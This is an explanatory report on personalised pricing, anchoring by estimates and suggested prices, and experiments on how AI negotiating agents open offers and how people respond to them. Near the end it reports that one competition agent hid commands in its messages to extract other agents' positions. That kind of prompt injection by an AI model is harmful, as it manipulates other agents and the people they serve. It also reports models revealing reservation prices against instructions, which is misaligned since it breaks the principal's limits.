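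The table shows the target that earns the seller the most on average at different levels of accuracy. It assumes the buyer's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere within the stated distance of $1,000. It also assumes he always counters with $600, accepts the midpoint if it is within his limit, and otherwise leaves.

| Prediction error | Best target | Opening price | Chance of a deal | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
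| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $200 | $900 | $1,200 | 75% | $225 | $113 |
| Up to $100 | $900 | $1,200 | 100% | $300 | $100 |
| Up to $50 | $950 | $1,300 | 100% | $350 | $50 |
| Up to $25 | $975 | $1,350 | 100% | $375 | $25 |

Cutting the error in the agent's estimate from $200 to $100 helps the seller mostly by preventing impasses, and the buyer loses little. Below $100, no impasses remain, so every additional dollar the seller gains comes from the buyer. This assumes that the agent acts on its estimate, which AI agents don't always do.

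The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, defends personalised prices in *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026). It argues that a shop loses a few cents if it guesses slightly too low what a customer will pay, but loses the sale if it guesses too high, so shops price below their best guess. The argument is sound but limited, because the discount shrinks as better data make the guesses more accurate.

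It also applies less to bargaining than to fixed prices. An agent whose buyer refuses $950 can offer $890, and it has learned something from the refusal. Overestimating his limit therefore does less harm, unless the opening price drives him away.

### Personalised prices without bargaining

Most research on personalised pricing concerns fixed prices, which a customer can only accept or refuse. The company sets the price directly from its estimate of what the customer would pay, so there is no counteroffer to predict and no difference to split.

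The strongest field evidence comes from Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). They worked with ZipRecruiter, a job-advertising site that charged businesses $99 a month. In their first experiment, they quoted randomly chosen prices to new customers and used the results to train a model of what different businesses would pay. They then tested the model's prices on a new group of customers.

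The best single price was $327, which the model predicted would raise profit by 55%. Personalised prices raised predicted profit by a further 19%, to 86% above what the company earned at $99. The second experiment supported these predictions.

Customers as a group were worse off with personalised prices than with the single price of $327, but more than 60% of them benefited. In the second experiment, nearly 70% of customers in the personalised group got a price below $327. These tended to be smaller businesses. The customers willing to pay the most, typically larger businesses, paid more. Dubé and Misra point out that someone who cares enough about inequality could prefer this outcome despite the overall loss to customers.

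However, these customers gained only relative to a price more than three times the $99 that ZipRecruiter had been charging before the experiment. A business that paid $250 would therefore count as having gained. The company later raised its standard price to $249.

Limiting the data a company can use doesn't necessarily help its customers. Dubé and Misra simulated several such limits, and some left customers even worse off overall than when the model used all the data. A 2024 paper by Rhodes and Zhou, cited in the FTC's draft, found that customers can be worse off when only some companies personalise prices than when all or none do. CCIA cites the same paper as evidence that customers can benefit when competing companies personalise prices. Both findings can be true, so the effect on customers may depend on whether a company's rivals have similar data.

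Customers can try to mislead the model, but they may not know which information matters. In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), people answered a survey after learning that a statistical model would use their answers to set a price. They were much less successful at manipulating the price when the survey covered a topic less related to the product, such as film ratings. They were also less interested in privacy when the pricing model was complex. A piano buyer might hide his income but not think to hide his search history.

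### What is known about actual use

FTC staff reported in January 2025 that companies sell tools for personalising prices, but the findings don't show how often anyone uses them that way. Staff reviewed documents from six firms, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six firms together had at least 250 clients. Some tools set prices for whole groups of stores, while others chose which shoppers got a discount. The tools closest to the piano example were for businesses that sell to other businesses, and can produce a targeted price for a quote negotiation in milliseconds.

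Many of the findings' examples of consumer targeting are hypothetical, and some of the firms denied that their tools set individual prices. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) accused the FTC's majority of rushing out the findings after only a couple of months of collecting documents. He later became the FTC's chairman, and the agency's 2026 draft still describes the extent of personalised pricing as "not well understood".

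*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) likewise reports that people suspect supermarkets, airlines and ride-hailing companies of using surveillance pricing widely, but that public evidence is limited. Most of the known cases involve location. A reporter found cheaper New York hotel rooms by making his browser appear to be in Phoenix rather than San Francisco. A company can vary prices this way without estimating the most that any individual would pay. A whistleblower claimed that a ride-hailing app charged more when a customer's phone battery was low. That would be closer to estimating an individual's limit, since the customer may have no other way home.

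Better evidence may come from an inquiry that the FTC began in October 2026. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the agency ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices. The inquiry also covers pay for drivers and delivery workers, whose reservation price is the lowest pay they would accept. The FTC has not accused any of the nine companies of breaking the law.

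### Disclosure rules and bans

New York State was the first to require retailers to tell customers when they use personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the law violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The federation appealed, and the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief in February defending the law. By April, the law was in effect and more than 60 bills on personalised pricing were pending in US states, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), the law firm FKKS also describes a growing number of class actions over the use of customer data in pricing.

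Some governments have gone further than disclosure:

| Place | Measure | Status in mid-November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey | Ban | Law |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October |
| New York State | Ban | Passed in June, awaiting the governor's signature |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed on 12 November, awaiting the mayor's signature |

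The New York City ban would take effect a year after becoming law. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) lists the ban's exceptions, which include insurance, loyalty schemes that customers choose to join, and discounts for groups such as veterans and teachers.

The FTC says it has no authority to ban personalised pricing outright. Its draft would have companies disclose what a personalised price is based on and which data they used, wherever customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. This may exclude many negotiations, because people who haggle over a used piano already expect others to pay different amounts. If the draft did apply, the seller would have to disclose that her $1,300 opening offer came from an estimate of what the buyer would pay. The buyer would then know not to treat the offer as evidence of what the piano is worth,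 though it could still anchor him.

New York City's bill covers any price that an algorithm sets even partly from personal data, so it would probably cover an opening offer that a company's agent based on a customer's purchase history. The bill is less clear about the rest of the negotiation. It defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular customer or device, which might include the customer's last counteroffer and how long they took to make it. An agent could ignore reply times, but it couldn't bargain without responding to the customer's offers.

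## Estimates, suggested prices and defaults that act as anchors

A number can affect a price even if neither the buyer nor the seller proposed it. Suppose an online marketplace shows an estimated value of $1,000 next to a piano. The buyer may dismiss the seller's asking price because he knows she wants more money. He may trust the estimate more because it seems to come from someone with no stake in the sale, even if the formula behind it is poor or the marketplace earns a commission on the price.

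The marketplace could also make $1,000 a *default*, which is what happens if a person does nothing, by filling in that amount on the offer form. The buyer would then send $1,000 unless he changed it. An anchor pulls the number he chooses towards itself. If the form is empty and he types $900 after seeing the estimate, when he would otherwise have typed $750, the estimate has raised his offer by $150. A default can work just by saving people effort, so it need not affect those who type their own number, but an anchor should.

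Like a first offer, an estimate can carry information, in which case the buyer is right to follow it. So evidence that prices follow estimates is not enough to show anchoring.

### Zillow's home valuations

The property website Zillow publishes value estimates, called Zestimates, for about 104 million American homes. It calculates them mainly from the prices of similar homes nearby. Asking prices would correlate with these estimates even if sellers never looked at them, because a better house gets a higher estimate and a higher asking price.

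Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, avoided this problem by using three changes Zillow made to its formula in 2019. The changes suddenly altered the estimates for most homes, although the homes themselves had not changed. Among 17,364 homes listed that year in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1% higher estimate raised the asking price by 0.73%. The effect was 0.58% among homes listed within about a month of a formula change.

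Buyers responded much less. With the asking price held fixed, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.08%, though this result comes from only 1,059 sales.

If the estimate for a $400,000 house rose by 5%, or $20,000, the owner would ask for about $14,700 more. At a given asking price, the higher estimate would also lead buyers to pay about $1,600 more. The full effect on the sale price is probably larger, because a higher asking price can also raise what buyers pay, but the study didn't isolate that effect.

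The formula changes are good evidence that the estimates themselves affect prices. But because Zillow made the changes to improve accuracy, they can't show whether sellers were anchored by the estimates or learned from them. *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that asking prices depended more on the estimate in cities that didn't require sale prices to be disclosed, and in neighbourhoods where homes varied more. This suggests that sellers used the estimate for information they couldn't easily get elsewhere, but people who know little about prices may also be easier to anchor.

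### How errors in an estimate reach the price

Zillow's estimates look more accurate than they are because Zillow updates them when a home goes on sale. Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow’s price estimates are* (2024) quotes a press report that about 94% of homes in Austin sold for within 10% of their last estimate. Zillow also keeps a hidden estimate that ignores the asking price. Only about 66% of homes sold for within 10% of this estimate.

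In Fu, Jin and Liu's Boston data, Zillow's estimates moved close to the asking prices once homes went on sale. The average estimate was about $782,000 before listing and $827,000 afterwards, while the average asking price was $831,000. The update can make the estimate more accurate, since the seller may know about things Zillow doesn't, such as a new kitchen. But a buyer who uses the estimate to judge whether the asking price is fair is partly checking the asking price against itself. He can't rely on the website's graph of past estimates either, because Zillow recalculates those with its latest formula.

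An estimate that is too high can affect a sale much as an ambitious opening offer does. *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* reports that owners of homes overvalued by Zillow listed them at inflated prices, later cut those prices by 2% and took three days longer to sell on average. The homes still sold for more than similar undervalued ones, but their owners were more likely to withdraw them from sale. The higher sale prices are weaker evidence than the formula changes, because a home that seems overvalued may have good features that the comparison missed.

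Errors could also spread, because Zillow uses one home's price to estimate the value of others. Suppose an estimate is $20,000 too high, sellers pass on 73% of the error in their asking prices, and the next estimates simply copy those prices. The error would then shrink with each round:

$20,000 → $14,600 → $10,700 → $7,800

If sellers passed on the whole error, it would stay at $20,000. In a more realistic simulation of 10,000 homes, Fu, Jin and Liu raised the estimates by an average of 20%. Asking and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. In the real market, the local disturbances at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic also faded within a few months and had little lasting effect on prices. This suggests that the market as a whole recovers, but the recovery doesn't help someone who bought a home while the estimate was wrong.

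### Suggested tips in taxis

*Default Tips* (Haggag and Paci, 2014) used data on more than 13 million New York taxi rides to measure how the tips suggested on card-payment screens affect what riders give. One vendor's screens suggested $2, $3 and $4 for fares below $15, and 20%, 25% and 30% for higher fares, which at $15 come to $3, $3.75 and $4.50. Riders just below and just above $15 had taken almost identical trips, so a jump in tips there would come from the screen. The study found that higher suggestions had a large effect on tips, but also that they led more riders to leave no tip by card.

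In February 2011 another vendor raised its suggestions from 15%, 20% and 25% to 20%, 25% and 30%. Hoover (2020), in *Asking for Too Much?*, compared its taxis with those of the first vendor, whose suggestions didn't change then. On trips costing at least $15, the higher suggestions raised tips by about $0.58 and didn't significantly increase the share of riders who left nothing. She attributes Haggag and Paci's result on missing tips to other differences between the vendors' screens. This is a fair criticism of their comparison between vendors, but it doesn't apply to a comparison between fares just above and below $15, where all riders used the same vendor's screens.

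Hoover also points out that the buttons aren't strictly defaults, because the screen doesn't select one in advance. The buttons could therefore work by saving effort or by anchoring riders. One way to tell is to look at riders who typed their own tip. If the buttons anchored them, those who saw higher suggested tips should have typed higher amounts.

In *Defaults and Decisions*, Donkor (2026) estimates how much each cause contributes. The online appendix compares typed tips on about 5.7 million 2010 rides with fares of at least $15.

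| | Buttons at 15%, 20% and 25% | Buttons at 20%, 25% and 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tip | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| Riders who used a button | 64% | 51% |
| Riders who typed a tip | 33% | 43% |
| Average typed tip | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| Riders who left no tip | 3% | 6% |

In taxis where the buttons were five percentage points higher, typed tips were only a third of a point higher. Even this small difference may not be due to anchoring. Some taxis had no 15% button, so riders who wanted to tip that amount had to type it. Tips near 15% made up 12% of typed tips in those taxis, compared with under 4% in the rest. By a rough calculation, those extra riders alone would raise the average typed tip by about 0.3 points. The same problem affects Hoover's finding that typed tips rose slightly after the 2011 change, which she takes as a possible sign of priming.

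The buttons therefore seem to work mainly by being easy to press. The 607 New Yorkers in a survey by Donkor thought, on average, that a 17.6% tip was appropriate, which is below the lowest button on the newer screens. On an average fare of $11.85, a rider who would prefer to tip 18% pays only 24 cents more by pressing 20%. An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Value of Norm Conformity and Menu-Opt-Out Costs* (Donkor, 2021), put the average cost of working out a different tip at 92 cents. Riders used the buttons less on higher fares, and also when the fare was a multiple of $10, which made the tip easy to calculate.

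Effort alone doesn't explain why riders stick with the suggested tip buttons, because the easiest way to save money would be to leave nothing. Riders also dislike tipping less than they think is right. In Donkor's 2026 model, effort and this dislike acting together account for 84% of the tendency to stick with the buttons.

Some riders, such as tourists, may also take the buttons as a guide to what New Yorkers normally tip. *Being prompted to tip more can influence you* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2022) reports later results from Hoover, in which residents responded less to higher suggestions than other riders did. Late-night riders, who are more likely to be tired or drunk, were 33% more likely to use a button.

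These results may not tell us much about larger purchases. A buyer who will waste 24 cents to avoid some arithmetic won't waste $200 on a piano to avoid typing a number, so if a suggested price moves his offer that far, anchoring or learning is a more likely reason. Defaults may also do more than save effort. Sullivan, Breslav and colleagues tracked eye movements in *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices* and found that defaults changed what people paid attention to and how they valued the options.

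### When high suggestions backfire

A laundry delivery app provides a stronger test, because the researchers chose the suggested tips at random. *The Effects of Tip Recommendations on Customer Tipping, Satisfaction, Repatronage, and Spending* (Alexander, Boone and Lynn, 2021) analysed 94,571 orders from 24,637 customers. According to Hoover's summary, raising the suggestions from 5%, 10% and 15% to 15%, 20% and 25% increased the size of tips but made customers nine percentage points less likely to tip.

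Whether that raises revenue depends on how many people tipped before. If 60% of customers left $3 on average, the app would collect $1.80 per order. If only 51% tipped, their average tip would have to exceed $3.53 for the app to collect more. (These dollar amounts are invented.) Donkor's 2021 model likewise predicts that suggestions set too high reduce revenue, because too many people stop using them.

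The evidence on resentment is mixed. Alexander and colleagues found no effect on customers' satisfaction or how often they returned. Warren, Hanson and Yuan (2021), in *Who's in Control?*, found that higher suggestions led to lower customer ratings in a large field experiment. It was apparently the same experiment, since they thank Boone and Lynn for the data. They compared high suggestions with low ones, while the original analysis also covered differences such as dollar amounts and percentages. Four further experiments by Warren and colleagues suggest that high suggestions make people feel less in control. The effect on ratings is plausible, but the field data are not strong evidence for or against it because they support both conclusions.

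A company can reduce the pressure by adding a lower option. Donkor estimates that adding a 15% button to the 20%, 25% and 30% buttons would give riders 69% of the benefit they could get from a better set of buttons, and reduce tip revenue by 5.4%. A marketplace could do the same by showing the buyer some of the lower prices that similar pianos have sold for, as well as the average.

### Suggested prices on marketplaces

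Resale, car and salary sites also give users prices or ranges to work from. People don't always follow them. Fu, Jin and Liu cite a study of Airbnb, the home-rental site, in which few hosts accepted the prices its algorithm recommended. A host who rejects a recommendation could still be anchored by it, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the recommendations had no effect.

A range gives each side a different number to use. If a site values pianos like this one at $700 to $900, the seller can cite $900 and the buyer $700, and both will sound well informed. Splitting the difference gives $800, the middle of the site's range. If the site had mistakenly set both ends $200 too high, at $900 and $1,100, splitting the difference would give $1,000, and the final price would also be $200 too high.

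Such errors are likely if a site calculates its suggestions from asking prices, which sellers often inflate to leave room for bargaining. If the site doesn't correct for this, its suggestions will be too high, and it may then use the resulting listings to calculate its next suggestions. In the housing data, this kind of error shrinks because sellers only partly follow the estimate, but software that always lists at the suggested price would pass on the whole error.

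A site could separate anchoring from learning by randomly showing users different suggested prices for the same item and telling some of them that the figure was an average of asking prices. Those users should discount the suggestion if they were learning from it. If they followed it as closely as everyone else, anchoring would be the better explanation. The site could also compare final prices to see how much of a deliberate error in the suggestion remained after bargaining.

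### Trust in an algorithm's offer

People may treat an algorithm's offer as if it were a neutral estimate. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of negotiations between businesses, between consumers, and between businesses and consumers. Participants made counteroffers closer to the original offer when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, because they thought algorithms were more precise and better informed about the market. This confidence had a larger effect on people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. Casting doubt on the AI's infallibility reduced it.

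Suppose a buyer would counter a $1,400 asking price with $600 if a human seller set it, but with $700 if an algorithm did. If they split the difference, he pays $1,000 in the first case and $1,050 in the second. The figures are invented, but they show how trust in the algorithm could cost him money even if the asking price is the same.

A well-informed algorithm won't necessarily make a fair offer. The marketplace's agent, which bargains for the seller, may have an excellent estimate of what the piano is worth and still open $300 above what it predicts the buyer will pay. The accurate estimate makes that opening more profitable without making it more honest. A warning that AI makes errors may still help the buyer, even though the high opening isn't an error, but the buyer might do better to ask whom the agent works for.

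Fu, Hanaki and Wang point out that Shen and Jin's studies used hypothetical scenarios, so they may overstate how much people defer to an algorithm when their own money is at stake. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, also found that people resisted unfavourable treatment less when it came from an AI. But when people in Fu, Hanaki and Wang's own experiment divided a known number of points for real money, they offered less to an AI than to a person. An algorithm has no better information than its opponent about the value of 100 points, so its supposed expertise gave people no reason to be generous.

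## How AI agents open and how people respond to them

Some language models that researchers have tested make more generous opening offers than people do, while others try to claim nearly all of the surplus.

### How agents open

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing a swap that either of the others could accept.

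The researchers then ran the same games with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game that estimated the other players' values and proposed the swap with the highest expected gain.

Suppose a Bayesian agent values blue chips at 80 cents each. If it offers ten green chips for ten blue ones, it gains $3 when someone accepts. Before any trading, there is a 69% chance that at least one of the other two players values blue chips at less than 50 cents and so would accept, which makes the expected gain $2.07. If the agent offers only eight green chips for them, the chance of acceptance falls to 56%, but the gain rises to $4 and the expected gain to $2.22. The agent does better with the less generous offer, even though the others will refuse it 44% of the time.

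In the study, Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. People mostly proposed equal swaps. The language models made conservative proposals, sometimes giving up to five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% of the largest possible total gain. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%.

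These percentages cover whole groups, so they don't show whether an aggressive proposer gained at the others' expense. The Bayesian agents accepted any swap that left them better off, so they never rejected one just for being greedy. No person played against an agent, and people might have reacted very differently.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from May 2024, and at least one later model opens much more aggressively. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. In negotiations with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. It got 67% of the surplus as the buyer and 48% as the seller, the best result of the three models in both roles.

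All 1,440 negotiations between these three models ended in a deal, so Gemini-3-Pro's aggressive openings never prevented one. But the agents had no alternative to a deal, unlike a piano buyer who can go to another shop. Gemini-3-Pro also conceded differently from the other models, so its opening offers may explain only part of its success. When it bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 54% of the surplus, which suggests the two sides' aggression largely cancelled out.

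Some smaller models concede nearly everything as sellers. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four OpenAI models in the sale of a house listed at $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller could accept no less than $225,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The table shows the results when the two sides could talk freely.

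| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's share of the surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 65% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% |

People settled in the middle of the bargaining zone, although neither side knew the other's limit. They may have split the difference. A buyer who answered the $240,000 list price with $220,000 would reach $230,000 that way, but the medians can't show whether buyers did this.

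The sellers were at least partly responsible for the low prices in the other rows, because those based on three of the models often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. The models also responded poorly to changes in bargaining power. In six further scenarios, Shah and colleagues varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. When the agents had details of the house and its neighbours, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near $235,000.

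Agents also tend to open with round numbers. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) gave many different production costs to sellers based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the sellers' opening prices clustered at 50 and other multiples of five. On eBay, sellers who list at round prices get lower offers because buyers expect them to come down. If people read an agent's round numbers the same way, they may bargain harder against it.

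An agent's opening therefore depends heavily on which model it uses, and its principal can also just tell it to open high.

### Whether agents are anchored

As more people use agents to buy things, an agent's opening offer will often go to another agent. In most experiments, high numbers seem to influence agents. A buyer's agent that was unaffected by them would protect the buyer better than an untrained person could.

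Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated sales of 161 items from Craigslist. The buyer's and seller's agents used the same model, and each had a target price. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer about the tactic. The table shows how much higher the final price was than in negotiations without either instruction, as a percentage of the gap between the two targets.

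| Model on both sides | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29% | 15% |

For a flat with targets of $2,550 and $1,530, an increase of 26% of the gap means the buyer pays about $265 more. The warning reduced the increase for every model, but only by about half for Qwen2.5 and by less for the others.

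The researchers then used reasoning models as buyers. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 lost about as much to the high opening as GPT-4o did, but with one it lost significantly less. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less even without a warning, and with one it paid no more on average than when the seller hadn't been told to open high. The paper concludes that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but o1 was less prone to it only after a warning.

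The higher prices may have causes other than anchoring. Splitting the difference would also raise the price after a higher opening, and the instruction may have made sellers tougher throughout. In one pair of negotiations over the flat, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150 without the instruction, and opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450 with it. If they had split the difference both times, the buyer's counteroffer would have had to be $400 higher in the second negotiation. That seems unlikely, so the seller probably conceded less as well, although a single pair of negotiations could differ by chance.

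Buyers based on GPT-4o and Llama 3 paid more when the seller opened high, but rated their satisfaction about the same or slightly higher. Takenami and colleagues suggest that these buyers treated the seller's concessions as a success. A language model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about how people would feel, and people usually report lower subjective value after an ambitious opening.

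Other studies rely on correlations between opening and final prices, which are harder to interpret. When Ríos and colleagues had models bargain with copies of themselves, the correlation was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the researchers first converted both prices to positions within the bargaining zone, from 0 at the seller's limit to 1 at the buyer's, and that conversion alone can create a correlation.

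Suppose a seller always opens at 60 and settles at 50. If the zone runs from 20 to 60, the opening is at 1.0 and the final price at 0.75. If it runs from 40 to 80, they are at 0.5 and 0.25. The two positions rise and fall together although neither price has changed. This doesn't explain why final prices in the study were also close to the opening prices. However, a buyer that could pay 70 and simply accepted a seller's opening of 50 would produce that result without being anchored.

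*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because the researchers controlled how much each agent cared about price. Two agents based on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In 123 deals for a saloon car, the final price closely followed the first price either agent named and was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price. This makes it unlikely that strong preferences explain both the opening and the final price, although the researchers didn't assign the openings at random.

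Their other main finding was that seller agents did slightly worse when they were given a ranked list of what the buyer cared about. This was because they gave buyers what they wanted and got little in return, when they should have been able to trade concessions on minor terms for a higher price. An agent making a personalised opening offer might similarly fail to use an excellent estimate of a piano buyer's limit. A company could get round this by calculating the opening offer separately and telling the agent what to ask for.

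An opening offer can also predict the outcome because it contains useful information. In Liang and Xu's experiment, only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. Buyers who opened proposed an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, and the correlation between opening and final quantities was 0.91. Buyers needed about twice as many goods when demand was high, so we would expect a strong correlation even if nobody was anchored. Sellers who opened proposed about 60 units on average, so their openings could reveal little about the right quantity.

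Who moved first hardly affected how the agents divided the surplus. Buyers got 54.1% of it when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. The agents' instructions about delay mattered far more. Buyers averaged 71% when their instructions said they would lose little by waiting and the seller would lose a lot, and 40% when the seller had the advantage.

### How people respond to an agent

Fu and colleagues had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points, some with another person and some with an agent based on GPT-5.4. One player proposed a division, and the other could accept it or make a counterproposal. If they still disagreed, the first player made a final offer. At each new stage, the first player's points lost 40% of their value and the second player's lost 60%.

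If both players cared only about points, the first mover would offer 16. She could keep all 100 points at the final stage, when they would be worth 36 to her. At the stage before, the second mover would therefore have to offer her 60 points, also worth 36 to her after one delay. He would keep 40 points, worth 16 to him, so he should accept 16 at the start.

The AI never opened below this amount and nearly always offered 40. In games where only the human player's points counted towards anyone's pay, it made this offer 128 times out of 130. People also offered about 40, averaging 41.7 to another person and 38.2 to the AI. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a mildly unfair offer from an AI rather than an extreme one.

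People accepted offers below 50 about equally often from the AI (86.0%) and from other people (85.3%). In a third version of the game, another participant's pay could depend on what the AI earned, and acceptance rose to 97.6%. This version is closest to a real sale, because a commercial agent also bargains for someone else. But participants may have been kinder to another student than they would be to a retailer.

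The first-mover advantage was larger in games with the AI, mostly because people gained more from moving first against it. The table shows average earnings in points after any delays.

| Human participant's role | Against another person | Against the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 |
| Moved second | 38.0 | 36.7 |

The earnings gap between people who moved first and people who moved second was about 6 points wider against the AI than against other people. First movers' higher earnings account for nearly four fifths of that increase. They offered the AI less than they offered people, and only 2% of games with the AI ended without a deal, compared with 8% of games between people. People who moved second earned only about a point less on average against the AI, so in this experiment people exploited the AI more than it exploited them.

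People also reported less anger and disappointment after bargaining with the AI. Anger was the strongest predictor of expected impasse in Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments, so people might be less likely to walk away when software makes an ambitious offer. However, Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and others in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Erlei and others in which many people preferred to bargain with a human even if it cost them money.

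Chen and Huang (2026) ran an experiment closer to a commercial negotiation, in which human retailers bargained with language-model suppliers over wholesale price and quantity. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

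The lack of conversation may have hurt the retailers, who couldn't argue that a price was unreasonable or ask the supplier to justify it. But the summary gives no separate result for opening offers, so the suppliers may have gained by conceding more slowly rather than through their opening offers.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 participants wrote instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, which then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. A language model scored the instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but claimed less in each one, while those with dominant instructions claimed more when they reached a deal. The scores cover an agent's whole manner, so the dominant agents didn't necessarily open higher.

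The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages to make other agents reveal their positions. Other agents gave it some of the lowest ratings in the competition, and the tactic wouldn't work on a person.

In a separate part of the competition, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people's ratings of the agents correlated moderately with other agents' ratings (*r* = 0.54), but they don't report the prices people agreed to. The negotiation records could show whether people paid more when an agent opened higher, although the researchers didn't assign the openings.

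### Agents on both sides in Anthropic's marketplace

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. In the version of the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

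Anthropic ran four versions of the market in all. In two of them, each employee had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since the average price was about $20. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because several buyers bid up the price. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing better opening prices.

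Employees rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, averaging 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 1 meant unfair to one side, 4 was neutral and 7 meant unfair to the other side. People could therefore have thought many of the deals were unfair, and the average would still be near 4 if the unfairness went in both directions.

The other survey results are more convincing. Employees were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals than with Haiku's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of 28 people who had Opus in one version of the market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, which could easily be chance. People seem to have had trouble noticing a difference of a few dollars per item, even when they could compare results across versions.

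Some employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively, and one told his to open with very low offers. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the instruction to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

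The higher opening price may not be the only thing that mattered, because the employees chose their own asking prices and aggressive sellers may have had more valuable things to sell. Even if the asking prices caused the whole difference, each extra dollar asked added only about 23 cents to the sale price. Splitting the difference would have added at least 50 cents unless buyers lowered their counteroffers in response. The comparison is rough because the two averages may cover different items.

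The agents sometimes split the difference. One seller's agent asked about $75 for an old folding bike. The buyer's agent suggested meeting "in the middle" at $55, although nobody had offered the $35 that would make $55 the midpoint. The seller's agent then proposed splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent agreed. The buyer's agent had presented its first offer as a compromise, so splitting the difference again took only about $10 off the asking price. If it had opened at $35, the midpoint would have been $55.

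The experiment shows that people may not notice when an agent gets them a worse price, and they would probably be even less likely to notice if they saw only one result. It can't show how a person would respond to an agent's opening offer, because agents negotiated on both sides.

### Whether an agent can exploit splitting the difference

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive a moderate or an extreme opening offer from an AI agent. We therefore can't directly measure whether an agent can exploit people's habit of meeting halfway, and have to infer it from studies of people and from the experiments with milder offers.

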